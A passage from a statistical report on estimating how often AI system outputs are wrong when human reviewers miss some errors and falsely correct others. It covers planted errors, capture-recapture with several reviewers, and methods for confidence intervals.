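Recchia and colleagues tried to make people more critical by showing half of them the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. This helped when the model's original answer was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much people improved from first guess to final answer. In a second experiment, people checked long answers from GPT-4 with their own online research and became more confident even in the wrong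 ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations from the AI system don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

How long a reviewer spends on an output is a poor indicator of whether they have caught an error in it. The online workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on correct ones, and their right and wrong verdicts took equally long. Workers who spent longer on the whole task missed fewer errors after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, but they also made more false corrections. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference.

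A reviewer can also notice an error without recording it. Reviewers in the *EduPanel* study could revise their own scores after seeing the AI's, and they did so in 21% of cases where the AI score was altered and 17% of cases where it was right. Many had no reason to revise, since their own earlier score may have been correct. But a log that kept only these revisions would hardly distinguish wrong AI scores from right ones, even though the reviewers' stated disagreement did so fairly well. A measurement of q therefore depends on which action the log records.

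### False corrections are too common to ignore

Some evidence suggests that people err mostly by missing things. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) compared routine labels at Duolingo, a language-learning company, with later, more careful ones. The labels record what a short sentence reveals about its speaker, such as that the person is vegetarian or a parent. For eight of the nine labels, precision was above 0.9, meaning that annotators were right more than 90% of the time when they applied the label. Recall, the share of sentences that should have had the label and did, was often about 0.5.

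If reviewers of AI outputs behaved like this, false corrections would inflate the estimated error rate only slightly. On average, the weighted estimate equals the true error rate divided by the precision of the corrections, so with a precision of 0.9 and a true error rate of 5%, it would be about 5.6%.

There are several reasons not to rely on this comparison. The annotators labelled sentences from scratch rather than reviewing AI outputs. Gao and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which a model and the original annotators had disagreed, and they refined the guidelines before relabelling, so some apparent omissions were changes of definition. The paper's figures also conflict. The paper reports recall above 0.8 for the labels "male" and "female", and at least one of these must have had precision above 0.9. That label should then score about 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of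 agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The paper gives 0.23 for "male" and 0.17 for "female".

The experiments with AI outputs suggest the opposite. At the rates in the *EduPanel* study, reviewers checking 10,000 outputs with 500 errors would make 220 real corrections and 950 false ones. Dividing all 1,170 corrections by the 44% catch rate would give an estimate of about 2,660 errors, an error rate of 26.6% instead of 5%.

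The Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier would fix this, but only if the evaluator knew the false correction rate very accurately. The observed correction rate would be 11.7%, and (11.7% − 10%)/(0.44 − 0.10) gives the true error rate of 5%. If the evaluator believed that reviewers changed 9% of right outputs instead of 10%, the estimate would be 7.7%, more than 50% above the true rate.

Office records can contain even more changes that don't fix errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live trials, clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it. Researchers commonly measured how much the text changed or how long it was, but you can't tell from either measure whether an edit corrected a mistake or changed the tone.

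False corrections may be rarer in ordinary work than in these experiments. Rejecting a value often took only a click, and people made fewer false corrections when they had to type a replacement. People who see many errors may also become suspicious of correct outputs. But no study here shows that the rate of false corrections is close to zero, so these differences are reasons to measure it in each workplace.

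### Nobody has tested rare errors

In every experiment in the table, at least a quarter of the outputs were wrong. The running example has an error rate of 5%, and many systems in use may be wrong less often than that. If reviewers look less closely when errors are rare, these experiments will overstate the share of mistakes they catch in a system that is seldom wrong.

Two of the studies are relevant to the question but don't answer it. Beck and colleagues made the first three values either all correct or all wrong, which had no meaningful effect on how workers judged the next seven. But the whole task took only about nine minutes, too short to show whether attention fades over weeks of nearly perfect outputs. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to build the radiologists' trust, then made 30% of the rest wrong. No comparison group saw errors from the start, so the study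 can't show how much the early correct suggestions contributed to the low catch rates.

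## How can the detection probability be measured?

An evaluator can measure the detection probability, q, by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, or by giving the same outputs to a second reviewer and comparing which errors each one finds. Both methods provide information that ordinary correction records lack, but both can overstate q, and so understate the error rate, when some errors are much harder to catch than others.

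### Why correction records cannot supply it

An error rate of 5% with q = 0.6 produces the same rate of corrections as an error rate of 3% with q = 1, so the corrections alone are not enough to determine q.

Recording more about each item doesn't solve the problem. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) explains why for patient data, where a model has to separate the chance that a patient has a condition from the chance that someone records it. The model's fit depends only on the product of these two probabilities, so an analyst can double one and halve the other, or swap them, without changing the fit. In the running example, an error rate of 60% with a catch rate of 5% fits the corrections exactly as well as the true values do.

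As one remedy, the paper describes letting the recording probability depend on only some of the features that predict the condition. For reviews, this would rule out most solutions that swap the catch rates and error rates. But halving every catch rate and doubling every error rate would still give the same corrections, and the analyst couldn't rule that out without also assuming a particular formula for each rate.

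*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) assumes that the labelling rate is constant and that any case with the same features as a labelled one is certainly positive. As explained earlier, the method underestimates q when right outputs share the features of corrected ones. It worked well in a demonstration with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points. A fifth of the positives were labelled, and Elkan and Noto estimated the labelling rate as 0.193 from 20 labelled points.

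A weaker assumption is that some identifiable group, which *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* calls an anchor set, contains only positive cases (here, errors). Suppose 50 outputs are certainly wrong because they have a blank in a compulsory field, and reviewers catch 45 of them. The catch rate in this group is 0.9. But blanks are easy to notice, so applying 0.9 to all errors gives an error rate of 3.3% instead of 5%.

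According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, the usual assumptions all attribute as many missing labels as possible to a low labelling rate. In a review process, this means choosing the highest error rate that the data allow, which is why Elkan and Noto's method gave 100% in the earlier example where every output looked alike. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) covers data with some wrong labels, as happens when reviewers make false corrections. The share of positive cases again cannot be identified in general, so the paper chooses the value that makes the positive and negative groups as different as possible.

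Methods that let the labelling rate vary between cases can err in the opposite direction. *PUe* (2026) warns that they may assign a rate close to 1 to labelled cases and close to 0 to the others. Each correction would then count as about one error, and the estimate would return to the raw 3%. The same corrections can therefore yield estimates at either end of the possible range, depending on the method.

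### Planted errors

If the evaluator plants 100 errors and reviewers catch 60, the estimate of q is 60/100 = 0.6. Dividing the 300 real corrections by 0.6 gives an estimated total of 500 real errors. Software engineers have used the same calculation, called error seeding, since the 1970s to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

Yin and colleagues plant errors to motivate reviewers and treat q as known, but they could also estimate q by recording which planted errors the reviewers catch.

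The evaluator should plant errors at random times because reviewers' attention varies. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors in the morning and 50% in the afternoon, and half of the real errors arrive in each. An evaluator who plants errors only in the morning will measure the detection probability q as 0.7 and report an error rate of 4.3%, when the true rate is about 5%. If the evaluator cannot alter the AI system's outputs, Yin and colleagues suggest adding tasks that the system cannot do, but they warn that this may distort the mix of items.

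The evaluator must also know the right answer before planting an error. If the evaluator instead reverses 200 yes-or-no outputs chosen at random, about 10 that were already wrong become right. Reviewers catch 60% of the other 190, or 114, so q appears to be 114/200 = 0.57 instead of 0.60, and the estimated error rate rises from 5% to 5.3%.

Planted errors must also look like real ones. Suppose reviewers catch real errors with probability 0.6, but half of the planted errors have a visible oddity, such as a different font, and reviewers always correct those. The measured detection probability q will then be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the estimated error rate will be 3.75% instead of 5%.

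Airports test baggage screeners with a similar method, called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reacts. How often screeners notice a weapon depends on its angle, the objects that overlap it and the clutter in the bag, so a screener's score depends partly on which pictures the software inserts. After each test, a message explains that the weapon was artificial, so that nobody searches the bag for it. AI outputs with planted errors need a similar safeguard, because a planted error that a reviewer misses would otherwise reach a patient or customer.

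Planting errors also makes mistakes more common in the items reviewers check. If a tenth of the items carry planted errors and 5% of the rest are wrong, 14.5% of the items will contain errors instead of 5%. This may make reviewers more alert. The measured q is then right for corrections made during the test, but may be too high for earlier ones.

#### Matching the difficulty of real errors

The mix of planted errors is harder to get right than their placement. In the earlier example, 300 of the 500 real errors are easy to catch, with a catch rate of 0.9, and 200 are hard, with a catch rate of 0.15. If 80% of the planted errors are easy, the measured q will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75. The estimated error rate will then be 3%/0.75 = 4%, whereas the true average catch rate of 0.6 would give the correct rate of 5%.

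The evaluator can correct for this by using the planted errors to measure separate catch rates for easy and hard errors. The mix of easy and hard errors among the planted ones then doesn't have to match the mix among real errors. Dividing the number of corrections of each kind by that kind's catch rate and adding the results gives 500 errors, as it did for the two departments earlier. Within each kind, planted errors must still be as hard to catch as real ones. The method also requires a way to sort the corrections into kinds, and enough planted errors of each kind to measure a low catch rate. Uncertainty in the catch rates widens the confidence interval for the error rate.

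*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested how much software errors vary in how hard they are to find. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task, made 408 versions with one planted error each, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Some planted errors were much harder to find than others, and the programs' original errors also varied in difficulty. Planting a few errors that seem typical is therefore unlikely to give a reliable estimate of q.

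*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) shows how to define kinds of planted errors. It tested language models as reviewers of research manuscripts, but the design would also work for people. For one kind of error, the researchers changed a "2.25×" speed-up to "2.5×" in the abstract and left the correct figure in the results. For another, they reversed a statement about the method that other passages still supported. A careful reader can find such errors by comparing parts of the manuscript. The rate at which reviewers catch them would therefore be a poor guide to how often reviewers notice a missing precedent in a legal draft, because the omission creates no contradiction.

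The analysis also grouped the results by planted error, because several reviews of the same error are not independent evidence of how hard errors are to catch in general. An evaluator who shows 5 errors to 100 reviewers learns how often reviewers catch those 5, but little about how often they catch others.

### A second reviewer

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from two incomplete lists of its members. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) traces the method back to a study of plague in England in the 1600s. Laplace used it to estimate the population of France in 1802, and Petersen used it to estimate the number of plaice, a kind of fish, in 1896.

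For AI outputs, the lists are the errors that each of two reviewers finds. Suppose the first reviewer finds 300 errors, the second finds 250, and 150 are on both lists. If the reviewers work independently, the second reviewer's errors are a fair test of the first reviewer. The first reviewer found 150 of those 250, so q₁ is about 0.6, and the total number of errors is about 300/0.6 = 500. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors and have m in common, the estimate is

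n₁ / (m/n₂) = n₁n₂/m = 300 × 250/150 = 500.

| | Second reviewer finds it | Second reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer finds it | 150 | 150 |
| First reviewer misses it | 100 | 100 (estimated) |

The second reviewer has to see the AI system's original output. Otherwise the errors that the first reviewer fixed are gone, and the two reviewers' lists of errors cannot overlap.

False corrections distort this estimate more than they distort the weighted count. Suppose each reviewer also changes 1% of the 9,500 correct outputs, independently of the other. This adds 95 entries to each list but only about one to the overlap, so the estimate becomes 395 × 345/151, or about 900 errors. The evaluator can prevent this by having an expert check every changed output (about 590) and removing the false corrections from both lists.

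#### When both reviewers miss the same errors

The estimate also fails if the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose there are 500 errors, 300 easy and 200 hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. Each finds 270 + 30 = 300 errors. On average, 300 × 0.9² + 200 × 0.15² = 247.5 errors are found by both, so the estimated total is 300²/247.5, or about 364. The reviewers have already found about 353 distinct errors, so the estimate accounts for only about 11 of the 147 or so that they both missed.

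Neither reviewer copied the other. They agree because an error that one of them catches is probably easy, and the other is likely to catch it too. When two reviewers have the same catch rates, the estimate is about

true number × q̄²/(q̄² + v),

where q̄ is the average catch rate and v is its variance across errors. In this example, v is 0.135 and the estimate is 500 × 0.36/0.495 = 364. Any variation in difficulty therefore pushes the estimate down.

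If two reviewers have opposite strengths, the estimated number of errors will be too high. Suppose there are 250 numerical errors and 250 wording errors. One reviewer catches 90% of the numerical errors and 10% of the wording errors, and the other does the reverse. Each reviewer finds 250 errors, but they have only 45 in common, so the estimate is about 1,390 errors instead of 500. Das and colleagues give a similar example with the same percentages, using two lists of people from two equally populous regions.

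In software inspection, where several people look for faults in the same code or document, underestimation seems to be the usual problem. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, write that real inspections do not fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method underestimates the remaining faults. They proposed a correction based on past experience, which an organisation can use only if it has such experience. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended the Mh-JK method, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others.

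For two reviewers, the simplest version of this method takes the number of different errors found and adds half the number that only one reviewer found. In the example, this gives 353 + 105/2, or about 405. That is better than 364 but still well below 500. With four such reviewers, the corresponding estimate would be about 450, but this would take four times the work of a single review.

### Independence among similar errors

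Splitting the errors into easy and hard ones removes the bias. Each reviewer finds 270 easy errors, and both find 243 of them, which gives an estimate of 270²/243 = 300 easy errors. The estimate for hard errors is 30²/4.5 = 200, so the total is 500.

Das and colleagues extend this idea to any set of recorded features X. They assume only that, among errors with the same X, one reviewer's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether the other found it. This assumption can hold even when both reviewers tend to miss hard errors, as long as X records what makes those errors hard.

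With many features, the evaluator needs a model to estimate each reviewer's catch rate, q₁(X) or q₂(X), from the overlap. The doubly robust method of Das and colleagues limits the damage if that model is wrong. In the notation used here, their estimate of the number of errors is the sum, over all errors that at least one reviewer found, of

D₁/q₁(X) + D₂/q₂(X) − D₁D₂/[q₁(X)q₂(X)],

where D₁ and D₂ show which reviewers found the error. If the catch rates are right and the reviewers are independent given X, each of the three terms averages 1 over all errors, including those that nobody found. Each error therefore counts as 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 on average.

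If the evaluator uses the wrong rates q̃₁ and q̃₂, the average count for an error with features X differs from 1 by

−(1 − q₁/q̃₁)(1 − q₂/q̃₂).

The bias is zero if either reviewer's catch rate is right. In the example with 300 and 250 errors found, suppose the evaluator sets the first reviewer's rate at 0.8 instead of the correct 0.6, but uses the correct 0.5 for the second. The estimate is still the correct total, 300/0.8 + 250/0.5 − 150/(0.8 × 0.5) = 500. If the evaluator also sets the second rate wrongly, at 0.625, the estimate falls to 475.

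This is an improvement over using a single reviewer, where a wrong q always biased the estimated error rate. But the evaluator estimates both rates from the same overlap, so they may well both be wrong. The method also does not correct for dependence between the reviewers given X. If X leaves out the difficulty of the errors, the estimate in the easy-and-hard example is again 364.

The weaker assumption makes the estimate less certain. Every kind of error must have some chance of appearing on both lists, and Das and colleagues show that the uncertainty grows when this chance is small, when reviewers find few of the errors overall, or when catch rates vary widely. Among the 200 hard errors, the expected overlap is only 4.5. If three errors appear on both lists, the estimate for this group is 300, and if six do, it is 150. In the doubly robust sum, a hard error that only one reviewer found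 counts as 6.7 errors, while one that both found counts as minus 31.

Das and colleagues used their method to estimate how many people were killed or disappeared in Peru's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000. An evaluator of AI outputs can test the reviewers' independence by planting known errors in the outputs, which nobody could do with the lists used for Peru.

### Three or more reviewers

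A third reviewer makes it possible to estimate false-correction rates as well. With two reviewers, each output falls into one of four groups, depending on who changed it. The groups' shares add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent, but there are five unknowns: the error rate, two catch rates and two false-correction rates. Capture–recapture with two reviewers works only because it sets the false-correction rates to zero, leaving three unknowns. With three reviewers, there are eight groups and seven independent shares, exactly as many as there are unknowns.

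*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) solves these equations for judges who make independent errors on yes-or-no questions. The equations have two solutions, because swapping right and wrong answers throughout doesn't change where the judges agree. Corrada-Emmanuel picks the solution in which the judges are more accurate in total.

In a test on 20,000 census records, three small neural networks predicted whether people had jobs. One of the two answers was correct for 2,000 of the records. The equations estimated that number at 1,776, while a majority vote put it at 3,583. But Corrada-Emmanuel had trained the networks on separate data and separate features to make their errors nearly independent. The errors of human reviewers who have similar training and see the same screen may be much less independent.

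In the easy-and-hard example, if three reviewers have the same catch rates as before and make no false corrections, the equations give about 315 errors, fewer than the 364 from two reviewers. They also give a catch rate of 0.89 and count many of the hard errors that only one reviewer caught as false corrections. These estimates are wrong but fit the expected counts perfectly, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the mistake.

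Corrada-Emmanuel proposes treating an irrational square root in the solution as a warning that the reviewers' errors are dependent. The true rates are ratios of whole numbers, so such a root means the errors cannot have been exactly independent in that batch. However, chance alone makes the errors of independent reviewers slightly dependent in almost any batch, so the warning cannot distinguish chance from a serious shared weakness.

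#### Models for correlated judgments

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested whether repeated judgments by the same language model are independent. They asked seven models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were right, with three different prompts and ten attempts at each item. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten attempts contained as much information as one or two independent judgments.

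The usual statistical model assumes independence, so it treats a judge's consistency as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers never contained the true value.

Zhang and Martinez add one number to the model to describe how strongly judgments of the same item are correlated. Estimating all the rates reliably then requires at least five judgments per item, compared with three when the model assumes independence. On the balanced set, the new model's 95% intervals for the share of right answers and for the rate of accepting wrong ones contained the true value about 90% of the time. But the model was still biased when the correlation was strong. In a simulation with ten judgments per item and a correlation of 0.75, it underestimated the sum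 of the two error rates, which was 0.25, by about 0.10.

The results also depended on the judge's skill, measured as the rate at which it accepted right answers minus the rate at which it accepted wrong ones. For a human reviewer, this equals the catch rate minus the false-correction rate. When the difference was between 0.2 and 0.5, the estimated share of right answers was off by 12 percentage points on average. The reviewers of teaching-video scores described earlier fall in this range, with a difference of 0.34. If the method were off by 12 points, it would be too inaccurate to measure an error rate of 5%.

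For the weak judges that Zhang and Martinez examined, revealing the truth for five to seven items reduced the average inaccuracy from 29 percentage points to 3. They chose those items so that the proportion of right answers closely matched that of the whole set. An evaluator could not do this without already knowing the proportion, so a random sample would help less.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) avoids the independence assumption by calculating an upper bound on people's average accuracy. The bound holds if a person is at least as likely to be right when another person is right as they are overall, which allows for some questions being harder for everyone. Two people then agree at least as often as the product of their accuracies, so a group's average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of its average agreement, counting each person's perfect agreement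 with themselves.

This bound is loose when errors are rare. The two reviewers who found 300 and 250 errors give different answers on 250 of the 10,000 outputs. Under the bound, their average accuracy after review is at most 99.4%, so at least 0.6% of their final answers are wrong, while the true figure is 2.25%.

### Which assumptions can the evaluator test?

| Method | Main assumption | What the evaluator can check |
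|---|---|---|
| Corrections and a group of certain errors | Reviewers catch errors in this group as often as other errors | Nothing, without other evidence about q |
| Planted errors | Planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones | Whether caught planted errors resemble caught real ones |
| Two reviewers | Independence and no false corrections | False corrections, by checking every change; independence, with planted errors |
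| Two reviewers and recorded features | Independence among errors with the same features | The overlap for each kind of error; independence, with planted errors |
| Three reviewers | Independence among right outputs and among wrong ones | Very little, because the model can fit perfectly even when it is wrong |
| Five or more judgments with a correlation model | The correlation follows a particular pattern | Whether the model fits the observed agreements |

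To check whether the planted errors are as difficult as the real ones, the evaluator can compare the planted and real errors that reviewers caught. In the easy-and-hard example, 90% of the real errors that reviewers catch are easy. If 80% of the planted errors are easy, 96% of the planted errors they catch will be easy. With enough errors, the gap between 90% and 96% shows that the planted set is too easy. The check can reveal only differences in characteristics that the evaluator records.

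An evaluator can also use planted errors to test whether two reviewers catch errors independently. Suppose both reviewers see the same 100 planted errors, 60 easy and 40 hard, and each catches about 60. If they were independent, they would catch about 36 of the same errors, but in this example they catch about 50. A planted set with only easy errors would not reveal this dependence, because each reviewer would catch 90% of the errors and both would catch 81%, as independence predicts.

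Four reviewers give the evaluator 15 separate numbers to estimate nine unknowns, which is enough to test whether a model that assumes the reviewers are independent fits the data. Das and colleagues note that their assumption can also be tested if it holds for more than one pair of lists, but they leave the details to future work.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* presents a test of whether q is constant. The test treats the uncorrected outputs that most resemble the corrected ones as errors, then checks whether the corrected outputs look like a random sample of all the supposed errors. But it requires the total number of errors as an input, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

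Two methods can agree because they share the same mistake. In the earlier example with 100 undetectable errors, planting errors that people can detect leads to an estimate of 400 errors instead of 500. Two independent reviewers would find 300 errors each, with 225 in common, so the estimate from their overlap is also 300²/225 = 400. To account for the other 100 errors, the evaluator needs experts who can detect what ordinary reviewers cannot to audit a random sample.

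## How wide are the confidence intervals, and when can they be trusted?

In the running example, the estimated error rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 5.6% if reviewers check every output, and 3.7% to 6.3% if they check a random fifth. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true error rate in 95% of repeated evaluations. These two intervals meet that standard only if the evaluator knows q exactly, reviewers have made at least a few dozen corrections, and each error is caught or missed independently of the others. The last condition fails if, for example, one careless reviewer handled a whole group of errors. If any condition fails, the interval will miss the true error rate more than 5% of the time.

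### The theorem behind the interval

According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws from the same distribution approximately follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), whatever the shape of the distribution drawn from, provided its variance is finite. If one draw has standard deviation σ, the average of n draws has standard deviation σ/√n, called its standard error. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval for the distribution's mean.

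The theorem applies here because the estimator is an average with one term per output. Theorem 5.1 of Yin and colleagues covers the average true answer, θ*:

√n(θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, σ*²), where σ*² is the variance of f + (Y − f) · ξζ / [(1 − ρ)πq].

The arrow means that the distribution on the left approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ*² as n grows. The evaluator estimates σ* with σ̂, the standard deviation of the n terms, and reports the interval θ̂ ± 1.96σ̂/√n. The chance that this interval contains θ* approaches 95% as n grows.

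The terms have mean θ*, as shown in the proof of unbiasedness, so by the central limit theorem their average is approximately normal around θ* when n is large. The same argument works for the error rate. Unlike unbiasedness, this result requires the terms to be independent of each other, and the theorem doesn't determine how large n must be.

### What determines the width

Suppose π and q are constant, nobody plants errors, and reviewers don't change correct outputs. Each output then contributes 1/(πq) to the error-rate estimate if a reviewer corrects it, and 0 otherwise.

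1. A reviewer corrects the output with probability πqε, so the average contribution is ε.
2. The average squared contribution is πqε × 1/(πq)² = ε/(πq).
3. The variance of one contribution is the average square minus the square of the average, or ε/(πq) − ε².
4. Averaging n independent contributions divides the variance by n, which gives

Var(ε̂) = ε/(nπq) − ε²/n.

The probabilities π and q appear only as a product, so missed errors reduce precision just as a smaller sample would. Reviewers who check every output and catch 60% of errors give the same precision as perfect reviewers who check a random 60% of the outputs.

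| Share of the 10,000 outputs reviewed | q | Expected corrections | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 500 | 0.43 points |
| 100% | 0.6 | 300 | 0.56 points |
| 20% | 1 | 100 | 0.98 points |
| 20% | 0.6 | 60 | 1.26 points |

If the evaluator turns a tenth of the reviewed items into planted errors, the last half-width grows from 1.26 to 1.33 points.

When errors are rare, the second term of the variance is tiny, and the interval's half-width, or margin of error, is about 1.96/√C of the estimate, where C is the number of corrections. That is 11% of the estimate with 300 corrections and 25% with 60. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends judging the margin relative to the estimate, because a margin of one percentage point is narrow for an estimate near 30% but useless for one near 0.5%. Reaching a margin of 20% of the estimate takes about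 96 corrections. With q = 0.6, reviewers would have to check 3,200 outputs to make that many corrections at an error rate of 5%, and 32,000 at 0.5%.

The usual formula for a proportion gives too narrow a confidence interval for a corrected error rate, because the corrected figure is an estimate and was not observed directly. For a corrected estimate of 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, the formula gives a half-width of 0.43 percentage points however many outputs were reviewed. This nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate about 87% of the time if every output were reviewed, and only about 49% of the time if a fifth were.

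The formula treats the 10,000 outputs as a sample from everything the AI system might produce. An evaluator who only wants the error rate of this batch can replace ε²/n with ε/n, because the number of errors in the batch is fixed. The half-widths then fall to 0.36 and 1.19 points. Choi and colleagues make a similar reduction when experts check part of a fixed set of answers.

The interval for the average answer is a little wider. The working behind Lemma 5.2 of Yin and colleagues implies that

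σ*² = Var(Y*) + the average of (Y* − f)² · (1/[(1 − ρ)πq] − 1).

For yes-or-no outputs, (Y* − f)² is 1 for every error and 0 otherwise. In the moderation example, where 10% of posts break the rules, the confidence interval's half-width is 0.69 points with full review and 1.32 points when a fifth is reviewed.

Unequal sampling gives some corrections much more weight than others. In the earlier example, reviewers made 90 corrections among difficult outputs, each standing for 3.3 errors, and 15 among the rest, each standing for 13.3. The half-width is 1.18 points, slightly smaller than with equal sampling. But the 15 heavily weighted corrections account for almost three-quarters of the variance, so the evaluator should check that 15 corrections, rather than the full 105, are enough for the normal approximation.

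### How a prediction model narrows the interval

Under partial review, part of the uncertainty comes from which outputs happen to go to reviewers. A prediction model g reduces it, because the luck of the draw then affects only the gap between what reviewers find and what the model forecast. If r is the true chance that an output with given features is wrong, the variance becomes

1/n × {ε/(πq) − ε² − (1/π − 1) · the average of [r² − (r − g)²]}.

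The factor 1/π − 1 is 4 when reviewers see a fifth of the outputs. It is zero when they see all of them, because the forecast then cancels out.

A model's forecasts of which outputs are wrong narrow the interval modestly when errors are rare. If the model only forecasts the correct error rates for difficult outputs (15%) and for the rest (2.5%), the half-width falls from 1.26 to 1.23 percentage points. A much better model, which correctly singles out 1,000 outputs containing 400 of the 500 errors, reduces it to 1.16. The same model would help more with experts who catch every error, reducing the half-width from 0.98 to 0.84, because forecasts can't remove the randomness in which errors an imperfect reviewer notices. A bad model can widen the interval. Forecasting a 10% chance of error for every output, twice the true rate, gives the same width as using no model, and any higher constant forecast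 gives a wider interval.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many expert ratings an automated judge can replace, assuming the experts are always right. Suppose a study needs the precision of 200 expert ratings, and the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the experts'. If the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 expert ratings are enough. Having the judge rate more items can't reduce that number below 60, or 200 × (1 − 0.7). When errors are rare, 70% is hard to reach. For example, the model that found 400 of the 500 errors in a tenth of the outputs explains only 29% of the variation in Z.

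### When q is itself an estimate

Theorem 5.1 treats q as known. If the evaluator instead estimates q from S planted errors, the estimate q̂ has variance q(1 − q)/S.

The delta method shows how this uncertainty carries over. It replaces a curved relationship with a straight line near the true value. Because ε̂ is the correction rate divided by q̂, overstating q by 1% lowers ε̂ by about 1%. The two quantities therefore have the same relative variance from this source, (1 − q)/(Sq), and multiplying by ε² converts it into a variance for the error rate:

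Var(ε̂) ≈ ε/(nπq) − ε²/n + ε²(1 − q)/(Sq).

With S = 200, the half-width under full review grows from 0.56 to 0.79 points. The added term does not contain n, so reviewing more outputs can't reduce it.

| Planted errors | All 10,000 outputs reviewed | 2,000 reviewed | Unlimited outputs reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.26 points | 1.69 points | 1.13 points |
| 200 | 0.79 | 1.38 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
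| q known exactly | 0.56 | 1.26 | 0 |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same split of the variance for AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, as do Choi and colleagues. Automated judgments are easy to collect in large numbers, so the first part soon becomes negligible and the number of human-checked examples determines the interval's width.

Their formula also covers false corrections, where the calibration burden is much heavier. If the evaluator estimates the false-correction rate a from S₀ outputs that are certainly right, the variance gains a term

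(1 − ε)² · a(1 − a) / [S₀(q − a)²].

The corresponding term for q has the factor ε², which is 0.0025 in the running example, while the factor (1 − ε)² in the term for a is about 0.9. Suppose reviewers change 1% of right outputs, and the evaluator tests the reviewers on 200 planted errors and 200 right outputs. The half-width under full review is then 2.4 points, almost all of it from uncertainty about a. The evaluator would need about 3,000 right outputs to reduce the uncertainty from a to the level of the uncertainty from q with 200 planted errors.

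The delta method fails when S is small, because dividing by an uncertain number gives a lopsided result. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, an exact 95% interval for q runs from 0.36 to 0.81. With a correction rate of 3%, these values imply error rates of 8.3% and 3.7%. The delta method gives a symmetric interval of 3.2% to 6.8% for the same source of uncertainty, which understates how high the error rate could be. As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each set of calibration results, which shifts the centre of the interval slightly.

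Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, avoid the straight-line approximation. They use exact binomial limits to build a lower and an upper distribution for each estimated rate. The lower end of their "melded" interval combines the lower distribution for the correction rate with the upper distribution for the catch rate, and the upper end does the reverse. A computer draws many values from these distributions and uses the 2.5% and 97.5% points as the ends of the interval. In their simulations, the method appeared to achieve its stated coverage, including with weighted samples. For weighted samples, the upper limit allows for one more positive case with the largest weight in the sample.

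### Too few corrections

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs and make 3 corrections, and the evaluator knows that q, the share of errors reviewers catch, is 0.6. The estimated error rate is 0.5%. The normal interval runs from −0.06% to 1.06%, so it includes negative rates, which are impossible, and zero, which can't be the true rate because reviewers found three real errors.

A better approach is to calculate an interval for the correction rate with a method suited to small counts, then divide both ends by q. Dividing by a fixed number doesn't change how often the interval contains the true rate. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval includes every rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a count as low or lower. For 3 corrections in 1,000, it runs from 0.062% to 0.874%.

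| Method | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.06% to 1.06% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.10% to 1.46% |
| Wilson | 0.17% to 1.46% |
| Bayesian, all correction rates equally likely beforehand | 0.18% to 1.46% |

The upper limit is more harmful than the negative lower limit because it is too low but looks plausible, so the problem is harder to notice. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the normal interval contains it only about 80% of the time. The interval excludes the true rate whenever reviewers make zero or one correction, which happens in a fifth of such batches.

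In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make a general case against normal intervals in small evaluations of language models. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the model's true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to estimate their variability, also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well, while the exact interval tended to be wider than necessary.

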